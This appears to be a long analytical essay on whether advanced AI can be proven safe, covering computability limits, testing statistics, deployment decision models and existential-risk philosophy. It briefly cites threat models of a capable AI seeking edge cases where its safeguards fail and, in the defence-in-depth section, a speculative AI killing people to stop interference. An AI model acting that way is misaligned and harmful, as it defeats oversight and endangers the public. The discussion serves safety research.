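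### Rice's theorem

Arguments that nobody can verify advanced AI usually begin with Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has that property. This applies to what a program does, such as whether it ever sends a password to a stranger, but not to features of its text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines.

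Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. It follows that no checker can always tell whether a program will send a password to a stranger. Suppose someone had such a checker. To find out whether a program M ever stops, they could write a new program that runs M without network access and then sends a password to a stranger if M stops. The new program leaks a password exactly when M stops, so the checker would also solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

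Rice's theorem still allows useful proofs. A checker that sometimes answers "don't know" can be right every time it gives a definite answer, and engineers can write their programs so that it gives one. The theorem is about checkers that must accept every possible program, so it did not prevent the developers of seL4 from verifying one program that they had designed for the purpose.

### Recent claims of impossibility

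Several papers from 2025 and 2026 reach stronger conclusions about AI. The three by Gumbau Mezquita, Yao and Hasan do not appear to have passed peer review. Gumbau Mezquita calls his paper a preprint, and Yao and Hasan name no journal or conference in theirs.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no algorithm for certifying the safety of highly expressive AI can be at once infallible (never certifying an unsafe system), complete (certifying every safe system) and tractable (finishing in a reasonable time).

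Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever on an unlimited range of inputs, whereas real computers are finite. Gumbau Mezquita reports that Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers could escape the theorem by restricting AI to finite systems that are certain to halt, because a verifier could in principle check every case. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can settle the question for any fixed, finite system. But the search may take too long to be practical. Chess has about 10^44 positions, and no computer could examine them all. He adds that an AI that rewrites itself could become any of an endless series of finite systems. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide for every logical statement whether it holds in all finite structures.

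This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that finiteness makes a universal verifier possible, but it is much less of an obstacle to a developer who wants to verify one system. The proof about the dam covers an unlimited number of cases without searching through them, because the engineers chose a design that made a short argument possible. Gumbau Mezquita's results on long searches concern the worst cases a verifier could meet, and he notes that they do not make every specification intractable.

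His argument about self-modification has a similar gap. He proves that, for certain rules of self-modification that turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next change will preserve its safety status. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate. But suppose a thermostat program replaces itself every night with a version that has a new target temperature, chosen by a rule that always keeps it between 15 and 25 degrees. The program may never stop changing, yet its programmer can easily prove that no version will ever have a target of 30.

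A thermostat is not a general AI, and Gumbau Mezquita would say that restricting how a system can change makes it less general. He discusses proof-carrying code, in which each program comes with a proof that it is safe, as one of several methods of containment. He argues that each method sacrifices the generality of self-modification, the speed of verification or the exactness of the guarantee. He may well be right about this trade-off, but his theorems do not show how much useful ability a developer would lose. He also argues that any system able to supervise a general AI must itself be a general AI, and so must need a supervisor too. This argument does not apply to proofs, because a simple checker can verify a proof found by a far more capable system.

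In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) claims to give five separate proofs that safe, highly capable AI is impossible. In the most striking one, Yao argues that the set of safe policies has measure zero. A policy here is a rule that assigns an output to every input, and a set has measure zero if it takes up no volume, as a line takes up none of the volume of a cube. A policy picked at random would then have zero probability of being safe.

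In a sketch of the proof, Yao argues that a small change in a network's parameters can always make a safe policy unsafe, so the safe set has no interior and "thus has measure zero". The last step is a mistake. The irrational numbers between 0 and 1 also have no interior, because there are fractions arbitrarily close to each of them, but their total length is 1. Yao also reports sampling 50,000 simple linear policies at random, of which 186, or 0.372 percent, had a probability of causing a hazard below 0.01. That threshold is looser than perfect safety, but the result suggests that policies meeting it are rare, which is very different from having measure zero.

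Even a correct proof of measure zero would be weak evidence about what a designer can choose. Among all the straight lines on a graph, those that pass through the origin have measure zero, yet anyone can get one by setting the intercept to zero. Yao makes a better point about training, which would almost certainly miss a very thin target if it followed an arbitrary path through the space of parameters. But developers steer training deliberately, and they can also add a safeguard outside the network. The override, for example, keeps the dam safe from flooding regardless of the controller's parameters.

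Yao also shows that checking a policy for perfect safety is coNP-complete. Roughly, a single bad input is enough to prove a policy unsafe, but there may be no short proof that a safe policy is safe, and nobody knows a checking method that is fast in every case. Yao argues that the worst cases matter even if they are rare, because a capable AI will search for the edge cases in which its safeguards fail. This argument confuses the worst input with the worst policy. An AI or an attacker may choose the input, but a proof already covers every input. The hardness result is about the worst policy that a verifier might have to check, and the developer chooses that policy. Still, a developer who trains a network without planning for proof may end up with one that nobody can verify, so the result is a reason to plan for verification from the start.

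Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, measures information by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of digits. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while the record of a million coin tosses almost always has high complexity. Hasan treats each decision of an AI system, together with its input and the policy it must obey, as one long string. He proves that any formal system has a complexity threshold such that it can never prove that a string both complies with the policy and exceeds the threshold. He concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every complex decision that complies.

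That conclusion does not follow. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a formal system cannot prove that any particular string has a very high complexity, so Hasan's combined statement is unprovable whether or not compliance is easy to prove. Suppose the policy is that a car must never go faster than 30 miles an hour. A checker can compare the AI's chosen speed with 30, however complicated the camera image is. It can certify every decision that complies without determining its complexity. Hasan advises attaching a proof to each decision instead of relying on one verifier that recognizes all good behaviour. This may be good engineering, but his theorem does not support it.

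### How much testing can show

When nobody can prove that a system is safe, the usual alternative is to test it, but mathematics strictly limits what tests can show. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is below 5 percent if p is larger than about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore put a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. For example, a thousand trials without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 0.3 percent.

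Some systems have to be far more reliable than that. Aviation regulators commonly ask for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. McDermid and colleagues mention a target of one dangerous failure in a million hours, which is much easier to test because a thousand copies running day and night could complete the required 3 million hours in about four months.

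An AI company could run many more copies. A million copies would finish even the 3 billion hours in about four months. But the company could probably get that much realistic experience only by releasing the product, which would expose its customers to the risk during the test. Wildavsky would accept some of this risk in order to learn. But releasing the product is a poor way to learn about a failure that could kill many people, because the first failure would be the disaster the test was meant to rule out.

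The formula also depends on assumptions that AI often violates. The trials have to resemble the conditions of use, but an attacker looks for conditions that the testers missed. Running a million copies on the same few tasks in mild conditions provides little evidence about harsher ones. If an update changes the model's behaviour, the old version's hours of operation are only indirect evidence about the new one. It also matters whether risk is measured per decision or over time. Yao calculates that an AI making 1,000 decisions a second, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure, would fail about every 11.6 days.

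Engineers can justify a shorter test if they have other reasons to expect a low failure rate, such as experience with similar systems or a proof about one component. Most of their confidence then comes from those reasons, so they have to consider whether the reasons are sound.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this can matter when someone claims that a disaster is extremely unlikely. The total probability of the disaster has two parts:

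P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety analysis puts a risk at one in a billion (10^-9), but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis is seriously flawed, in which case the risk is one in a hundred. The case where the analysis is sound adds about 10^-9 to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 10^-3 × 10^-2 = 10^-5. The total is therefore about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed figure. Making the analysis more precise would hardly change this, because nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the analysis is flawed.

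The same reasoning favoured lifeboats on Hansson's unsinkable ship. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg distinguish three ways an argument can fail: the underlying theory may be wrong, the model may not fit the situation, or the calculation may contain a mistake. A computer-checked proof nearly eliminates mistakes in the calculation but leaves the other two possible. In 1954 the American nuclear test Castle Bravo released about two and a half times the energy its designers had predicted, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Checking their arithmetic would not have revealed this error. Ammann similarly argues that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust in verified systems comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions around the proofs, so people need to examine those most carefully.

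The weak point of the calculation is the risk that remains if the argument is flawed. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Bread dough is safe, for example, even if a chemist gives a bad proof that it cannot explode. For advanced AI, people disagree enormously about what the risk would be without a sound argument, so the formula cannot produce a figure that everyone would accept. But it does limit how much a single argument can establish. If the risk would be one in a hundred when the argument is flawed, nobody can claim a total risk of one in a billion unless the chance of a flaw is below one in 10 million, and very few arguments deserve that much confidence.

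A second argument can reduce the part of the risk that comes from flawed reasoning. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. That part of the risk then falls from 10^-5 to 10^-8. It falls much less if both arguments rely on the same false assumption, just as safeguards that share a weakness can fail together.

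### How ARIA's programme changed

ARIA's programme is the largest practical test of these ideas described here, and it has changed a lot since 2024. Early on, ARIA compared the guarantees it wanted with what people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Dalrymple's thesis had three technical areas: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to produce systems that pass the checks, and applications such as balancing an electricity grid. The machine learning work was meant to answer the objection that provably safe systems would be too expensive or perform too badly to compete.

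Dalrymple also had a political aim. He hoped scientists around the world would agree that developers should use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In his model, developers might keep to such an agreement if the work took less than 15 years and if, in the meantime, guaranteed systems delivered more than 5 percent of the value of unconstrained AI.

The first large change came in November 2025, when ARIA stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning work shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. A dedicated team seemed less valuable to him because "we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default." After he told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants,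 the agency's chief technology officer asked whether they should stop the selection immediately.

Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, and her May 2026 thesis gives two reasons for the new direction. The first is the speed of AI progress, which led ARIA to move £18 million from machine learning to the tools. The second is that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely." The programme would therefore focus on "accelerating improvements to societal resilience instead". The current programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, adds that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". If anyone can obtain a dangerous model, a gatekeeper around one developer's model does not protect against the others.

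These reasons reflect a change in the expected value of a guarantee on one system when many other systems have none, not a mathematical failure. ARIA did not find that the proofs were impossible. It cancelled the part of the programme that would have tested whether verified AI systems could compete with ordinary ones, so that question remains open.

Mathematics is still central to the programme, but it now serves a different purpose. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use, including code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly rely on the open internet instead of dedicated wires. A proof about such a firewall would rule out specified faults in one component,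 making society more resilient to an attack by an unverified AI.

Ammann lists several risks to the plan. It assumes that AI agents can do much of the work without people having to trust them blindly, but how much they can help depends on how reliable they are. She also leaves open whether developers will still be able to steer frontier models reasonably well through 2030. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

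## What decision models say about prevention, recovery and waiting

A developer who cannot prove that a technology is safe must still decide whether to deploy it now, wait for better evidence or prepare to recover from failure. Decision theorists compare these options by assigning a probability and a value to each possible outcome. The results depend heavily on a few assumptions, some of which favour prevention while others favour resilience.

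### Quasi-option value

Wildavsky wanted to keep options open for later generations, and environmental economists had already worked out how to value an open option. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are neutral about risk.

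Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model in its simplest form. An owner who develops the land in the first period cannot undo this in the second, whereas an owner who preserves it can still do either. Nobody knows at the start how valuable each use will be, but everyone knows by the second period. An owner who waits can therefore choose the better use once the facts are in, and the extra value of doing so is

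E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

where E means the probability-weighted average. The left-hand term is the average result of choosing after learning the truth. The right-hand term is the result of choosing whichever use looks better on average. The difference is quasi-option value, and it is never negative, because an owner who learns something can always ignore it.

This model covers all-or-nothing choices. When people choose how much to invest, irreversibility does not always favour delay. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it favours delay in more cases than economists had recognized, but not when people strongly dislike uneven consumption over time.

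### A worked example

Suppose a company can deploy an AI system this year or next year. The numbers are invented, and they measure benefit and harm to everyone, not just to the company. If the company deploys now, the system brings a benefit of 20 this year. After that it brings 100 if it is benign, which has a probability of 80 percent, and −300 if it is harmful. Nobody can withdraw the system once it is in use. Deploying now is worth

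20 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 40.

An analyst who asked only whether to deploy now or never would recommend deployment, since never deploying is worth zero.

If the company waits a year and learns the truth, it gives up the 20 but deploys only a benign system, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80. If it waits and learns nothing, its best option is to deploy a year late, which is worth 80 − 60 = 20. The quasi-option value is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it, or 80 − 20 = 60.

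The company's actual gain from waiting is only 40, because deploying now would already have been worth 40. Fisher argued that these two measures of option value are equivalent, but Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains how they differ. Quasi-option value is the value of learning to someone who will wait regardless. The smaller figure is how much someone who is going to learn gains by waiting instead of acting now. The company can avoid confusing the two by directly comparing the 80 from waiting with the 40 from deploying now.

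If the company could learn nothing by waiting, it would be choosing between 20 and 40, and waiting would be a mistake. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, likewise says that delay gains nothing if it cannot reduce people's ignorance. Anyone who proposes to wait should therefore be able to say what they expect to find out.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if tests miss some harmful systems. Suppose a year of testing clears every benign system but also a fraction m of harmful ones. Waiting is then worth 80 − 60m, which is more than the 40 expected without waiting as long as m is below two thirds. Tests that caught only half of all harmful systems would still justify the delay, because waiting a year reduces the expected value by only 20, while a harmful system causes a loss of 300.

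The case for delay also depends on which choice is irreversible. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where governments may be unable to recover money spent on cutting emissions, but some of the warming that occurs while they wait is also irreversible. A model that includes only one of these losses will be biased towards the choice that avoids it.

### Withdrawal and pilots

So far nobody could withdraw the system. Now suppose the company can withdraw a harmful system after the first year, at a loss of L instead of 300. Deploying now is worth

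20 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × L = 100 − 0.2L,

which is better than waiting whenever L is below 100. The company learns the truth either way, but by deploying it also collects the 20. Under these conditions Wildavsky was right that trial and error is better than holding back. The largest acceptable loss is the first-year benefit divided by the probability of harm, so if only one system in a hundred were harmful, the company could accept a loss of up to 2,000.

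L has to include the cases in which withdrawal fails. If the loss is 50 when withdrawal succeeds and the full 300 when it fails, the average stays below 100 only if withdrawal succeeds more than 80 percent of the time. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, though it may not notice the harm in time. A company that has released an open-weight model cannot recall the copies, so it should expect a loss much closer to 300. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, says reversibility is a matter of degree and adds that delay can mean missing an opportunity altogether.

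A company may also learn little by waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how businesses adopt AI, adds the option of a small pilot. The pilot costs something but lets the business learn how the technology works in its own organization. In the worked example, a pilot that cost 10 and revealed the truth would be worth 70, compared with 40 for deploying now and 20 for waiting without learning anything. Supporters of both views of safety could accept this compromise if the harm would show up in a small trial. If the harm appears only when millions of people use the system, a successful pilot is weak evidence that the system is harmless.

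### A rival who may not wait

Suppose again that deployment is irreversible, and that a rival will deploy the same system in the second period with probability q, whether or not it is harmful. If the company waits, everyone still suffers the harm of 300 whenever the system is harmful and the rival deploys it. Waiting is now worth

80 − 0.2 × 300 × q = 80 − 60q.

Waiting is worth less than deploying now, which is worth 40, when q is greater than two thirds. If the rival is certain to deploy, waiting is worth 20. The difference in that case is the first year's benefit, because the company's choice doesn't affect whether the harm happens.

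This calculation assumes that the company doesn't care who deploys a benign system. If it cares only about its own benefits and the rival would take all the later ones, waiting is worth 80 − 140q, which falls below 40 once q exceeds about 29 percent. If the two agreed to share the later benefits equally, the threshold would return to two thirds.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a race to build artificial general intelligence in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would hit both sides. The cost of the catastrophe appears in both players' calculations, so it cancels out when either compares deploying with waiting. Tan concludes that even an enormous shared catastrophe would not deter them, and that they may deploy even when they expect the result to be worse than nothing. Tan therefore recommends sharing the prize and making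 developers liable for the harm they cause.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that the rival will accelerate, which Tan treats as the default because the race is already under way. If the harm in the worked example is D instead of 300, waiting is better whenever D × (1 − q) is more than 100. When the rival is certain to deploy, as in Tan's model, q is 1 and the size of D makes no difference. But if there is any chance that the rival will hold back, a large enough D makes waiting better. With a harm of 3,000, for example, the company should wait unless it is about 97 percent sure that the rival will deploy.

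Other models reach different conclusions. According to Tan, the economist Helen Weeds found in 2002 that enough uncertainty can lead both sides of a race to delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a study by Fudenberg and Koh of two firms that share the danger of a disaster. They found that low risk sustains a perpetual race while high risk rules one out, and that the firms have a harder time pacing themselves when they can hide their capabilities.

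Hidden capabilities matter because each side's estimate of q can be partly self-fulfilling. Two companies that expect each other to wait will both prefer to wait, but if they expect each other to deploy, each has a reason to deploy first, even though both would do better by waiting. Inspections could prevent this, even if they revealed nothing about whether the system is harmful. But people in a race may not calculate this carefully. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players in a two-person game turned to unsafe development when they fell behind.

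### Three layers of defence

The company's choice was mainly about when to deploy. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg instead ask how to divide money between prevention and recovery in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). In their model, a danger causes human extinction only if it gets past three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. This is a narrow use of "resilience", since responding to a catastrophe also absorbs harm.

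The probability of extinction is

p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the danger causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that this catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. Suppose these are 10 percent, 20 percent and 5 percent. Then p is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or one in 1,000. Halving any of the three factors reduces p to one in 2,000, because the other two stay the same. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to compare relative reductions. Cutting a factor by two percentage points helps most where the factor is smallest: it reduces p by 40 percent if applied to e but by only 10 percent if applied to g.

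The best way to divide the money then depends on cost. Suppose the first halving costs $8 billion for prevention, $2 billion for response and $1 billion for resilience, and each further halving in the same layer costs twice as much as the last. A planner who always buys the cheapest halving would spend $13 billion on response and resilience, reducing p by a factor of 32, before spending anything on prevention. Prevention would come first if its first halving cost the least. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that planners with a large budget should usually fund all three layers, since each becomes more expensive to improve. Planners with a small budget may do better to fund only one.

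Some layers of defence are barely worth funding for a particular danger. If a large asteroid strikes the Earth, the catastrophe will almost certainly be global, and there is little anyone can do to contain it. Planners would do more good by spending the money on deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies.

Spending on resilience does better in the model partly because only extinction counts as a loss. A planner who also cares about smaller catastrophes may divide the money differently, because halving c also halves the number of catastrophes that would kill millions without ending humanity, whereas halving e does nothing for their victims.

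Planners often estimate each layer's failure rate separately and multiply the results, which can understate the risk if the layers tend to fail together. The formula does not require independence, because g and e are the probabilities of failure given that the earlier layers have already failed. Suppose each of the three layers normally fails 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, but there is a 1 percent chance of a crisis that disables all three. Multiplying the usual failure rates gives 0.1 percent, while the true probability is about 1.1 percent, or 11 times as high. Halving the ordinary failure rate of one layer would then reduce the total by less than 5 percent, so the planner should work on the crisis first. Experiments are needed to measure how often real safeguards fail together.

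An advanced AI system might cause such a crisis. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider a scenario, which they describe as speculative, in which a system learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. Nobody would have foreseen the danger, so prevention would be weak. The harm could spread in a few large steps, leaving little time to respond. And because the system would be acting deliberately, it could anticipate people's plans for survival, which an asteroid cannot do. If this scenario is possible, planners cannot assume that shelters and food stores would protect people as well against AI as against other disasters.

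In this model, someone who demands absolute safety wants one of the factors to be zero. Perfect prevention would make the other two layers unnecessary for that danger, but they are still needed if prevention fails even one time in 100.

### Dangers that repeat

A society usually faces a danger year after year, so a yearly risk that seems tolerable can make disaster almost certain over a long enough time. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through a century without one is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. For 500 years, the chance is less than 1 percent.

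The result is very different if the risk keeps falling. Suppose it starts at 1 percent a year and halves every decade. The chance of surviving the first century is then about 82 percent, and it stays there however many centuries follow, because the later risks add up to almost nothing. A society can therefore have a good chance of surviving indefinitely without ever reaching zero risk, as long as the risk falls fast enough. If it were 1 percent a year in the first decade, half that in the second, a third of that initial rate in the third and so on, the chance of survival would be 75 percent after a century but only 47 percent after 10,000 years, and it would continue to fall toward zero.

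These figures can be consistent with both a demand for safety and a plan for resilience. The deciding factor is whether people use the early years to reduce the later risk. This affects how to judge a pause in AI development, which does not necessarily make each year safer.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates two sources of danger from AI. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world and accumulates for as long as the model is there. Step hazard comes from advancing to a more capable model and depends on how far developers advance, not how fast. Going more slowly therefore adds months of state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged. A full pause removes the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues. The company in the worked example could wait safely only because no dangerous system was already in use.

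Gan examines a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to limit each frontier company to a risk of, for example, 1 percent a month. That adds up to about 11 percent over a year and about 26 percent over 30 months, so the limit is not very strict, but it is hard to meet in Gan's scenario. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Research would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times, which would take at least 17.2 months with all of the company's computing power devoted to safety. Development could last at most 30 months before a rival caught up, so the company could not meet both the limit and the deadline if safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes.

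Gan's preferred strategy is for the company to do safety research first and then repeat its original development schedule, which by then takes a smaller share of its computing power because the total has grown. At the lowest productivity of safety research for which this works, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. But the 75 percent comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. His model is better evidence that the order of the work matters than that any particular pause would succeed.

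### Can safety measures make failure worse?

All of these models treat a safety measure as something that reduces harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety*, argue that for AI it may increase harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which will improve her grip and help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall. Without the chalk she may break a few bones, but with it she may fall from higher up and die, so helping her climb more safely is wrong in this case.

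Their argument about AI has four premises. First, an AI system is certain to have a serious safety failure, which they define as one that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. Second, the more powerful the system is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome. Third, safety measures delay the first failure, so the system will be more powerful when it happens. Fourth, people should not do something if they expect it to make things worse. The argument does not apply to most ordinary precautions. Sterilizing a scalpel, for example, does not make scalpels more dangerous over time.

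Suppose an AI system without safeguards would fail this year and kill 10,000 people, while the same system with safeguards would fail in ten years and kill 10 million. Even if the safeguards had a 99 percent chance of preventing the later failure, expected deaths would be 100,000, ten times as many as without them. The argument that safeguards can increase harm by delaying failure therefore does not depend entirely on failure being certain.

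Optimists reply that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, which limits its reliability. They add that harm requires much less precision than safety does, and even if safety and danger were evenly matched, danger would sometimes get ahead. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can make AI perfectly safe, but they don't make failure certain within any particular period. If human fallibility kept the risk at 0.1 percent a year, the chance of getting through a century would still be about 90 percent.

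Others would accept that failures will happen and try to limit the damage, like someone who puts a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as developing antiviral drugs, but they doubt that these would be reliable enough against a final catastrophe, and they point out that nothing can bring back the dead. They also argue that such measures can do harm by making the time of failure less predictable. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before failure. A failure in year five causes damage of 25. If failure is equally likely in year two or year eight, the average time is still five years, but the average damage is 34. They concede that some measures both help prevent a fall and soften it. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher and give her something to grab on the way down.

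The most serious problem with the argument is that it covers only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss this themselves, with the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should save it, even though the first successful attack will then be much larger. They reply that AI is a less clear case, because a small disaster might make a larger one less likely.

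That reply makes the argument depend on how people react to small disasters. In the invented example, 10,000 deaths might lead people to stop, or to learn enough to prevent the later failure. The safeguards are better unless the chance of this is higher than the chance that the safeguards would prevent the later failure. Cappelen and colleagues argue that institutions would struggle to learn from one AI failure before the next, which suggests that the chance would not be very high. If so, withholding the safeguards would probably just add 10,000 deaths to the later 10 million.

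They also argue that if giving the climber chalk is wrong once, it is wrong on every climb. But a climber who falls must start again from the ground, while a company whose AI fails still has the model and can continue from the same level of capability. Repeated small failures keep the danger low only if each one sets development back.

Readers made two other objections when the abstract appeared on an online forum. One asked whether the argument assumed its conclusion. Another, who had skimmed the paper, replied that the climbing example fits very badly with the main safety measure people were calling for, which was to pause or halt development. The second objection is convincing because a pause keeps the climber from going higher, so the premise that safety measures make AI more powerful before it fails is false for pauses. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some research and restrictions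 on hardware as possible consequences of their argument.

It is most plausible for measures that mainly make people willing to build and use more powerful systems. They suggest, for example, that AI which seems safe will attract more funding and so speed up the development of dangerous AI. Finding out whether a given measure has this effect would take evidence about how companies and investors behave.

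### The probabilities and the losses

These models take probabilities and losses as inputs and cannot estimate them. In the original worked example, with no rival and no possibility of withdrawal, the company should wait if the probability of harm times the size of the harm exceeds 20, the benefit it gives up this year. With a harm of 300, the threshold probability is about 6.7 percent. Someone who puts the probability at 5 percent should therefore deploy, while someone who puts it at 20 percent should wait, even though they agree about everything else.

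The size of the loss can matter even more. The OECD describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which including quasi-option value justified somewhat more conservation, but made much less difference than the choice of how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. The OECD says that few such studies exist, so nobody knows whether this is typical.

A person who thinks no benefit could justify a harm is in effect treating the loss as infinite. Any chance of that harm above zero then favours waiting, but only because the person assumed an infinite loss. The calculation gives no answer if waiting also carries even a tiny chance of an infinite loss, for example because a more reckless rival deploys first.

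Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that a sceptic might refuse to assign probabilities to the future of AI. Such a sceptic can still use a model to find the turning point and ask whether the evidence shows that the risk is clearly above or below it. In the example, the sceptic would ask whether the chance of harm is well above 6.7 percent, which is easier than estimating that chance exactly.

It also matters who bears the loss. The harm of 300 was the total for everyone. If the company bore only a tenth of that, its expected loss would be 20 percent of 30, or 6, which is less than the 20 it would give up by waiting. It would deploy now, while the public, using the same model and probability, would want it to wait.

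## Whether humanity's long-term safety is a state or a set of open options

Resilience requires people who can still recover, learn and choose again. The hardest case for the resilience view is therefore a loss that would leave nobody able to do so. Philosophers call the danger of such a loss an existential risk. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organization Forethought, defines it as a risk of the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. A worldwide dictatorship that never ended would qualify, even if everyone survived it.

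### Sustainable trajectories and existential security

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that humanity should aim for a sustainable trajectory, not a sustainable state. He compared humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket is stable on the launch pad and in deep space, but not in between. Throttling back to hover would keep it in place for longer, but it would crash once its fuel ran out. It does better to burn fuel faster for a while to escape the Earth's gravity.

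The analogy explains why the position that looks safest today may not lead to lasting safety, but it doesn't show that humanity is in mid-air. If people could stop at their present technology and live well for a million years, they would still be on the launch pad, with no need to take off. Bostrom thinks stopping for good would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would give up nearly everything it could become, though someone who cares less about the distant future need not agree.

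Bostrom also suggested a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, which says that people who want to do good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule doesn't specify what the best future would look like. Bostrom suspected that present ideas about value are confused, and he wanted later generations to be able to work out what is valuable and act on it.

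In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord called the aim "existential security", a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. Keeping it low is the hard part, because repeated risks add up. Ord thought that once humanity had reached existential security, it could begin a "long reflection". William MacAskill, who promoted the idea with him, describes the long reflection in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) as a stable state of the world, safe from calamity, in which people debate what the most flourishing society would be.

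These proposals draw on both views of safety. They put preventing irreversible harms ahead of almost everything else, much as someone who demands absolute safety would, although they don't require zero risk. But they give it this priority because later people will know more and should be able to decide for themselves, which resembles Wildavsky's reasoning.

MacAskill's newer idea, viatopia, is more general than the long reflection. It is any intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. He contrasts it with utopianism, which aims for a chosen ideal society, and with what the futurist Kevin Kelly called protopianism, which solves the most urgent problems one at a time. Past utopias mostly look dreadful to later generations. Solving problems one by one has a better record, but he doubts that people can use it to decide which problems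 to tackle first when superintelligent AI raises many huge ones at once. The mathematician John von Neumann was closer to the protopians. In 1955, he wrote that "the only safety possible is relative" and expected it to come from a long series of small, correct decisions.

Forethought gives a provisional list of what a viatopia might need, such as material abundance, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war. The list also includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible and making the arrangement stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it, and these two aims conflict. A long reflection has the same difficulty. If it lasted for centuries, somebody would have to stop every impatient group from building a dangerous weapon or seizing power, and whoever could do that might also be able to make their own rule permanent.

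### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) explains why someone might accept that danger. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, which cannot be put back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that humanity has not drawn one yet to luck.

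Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

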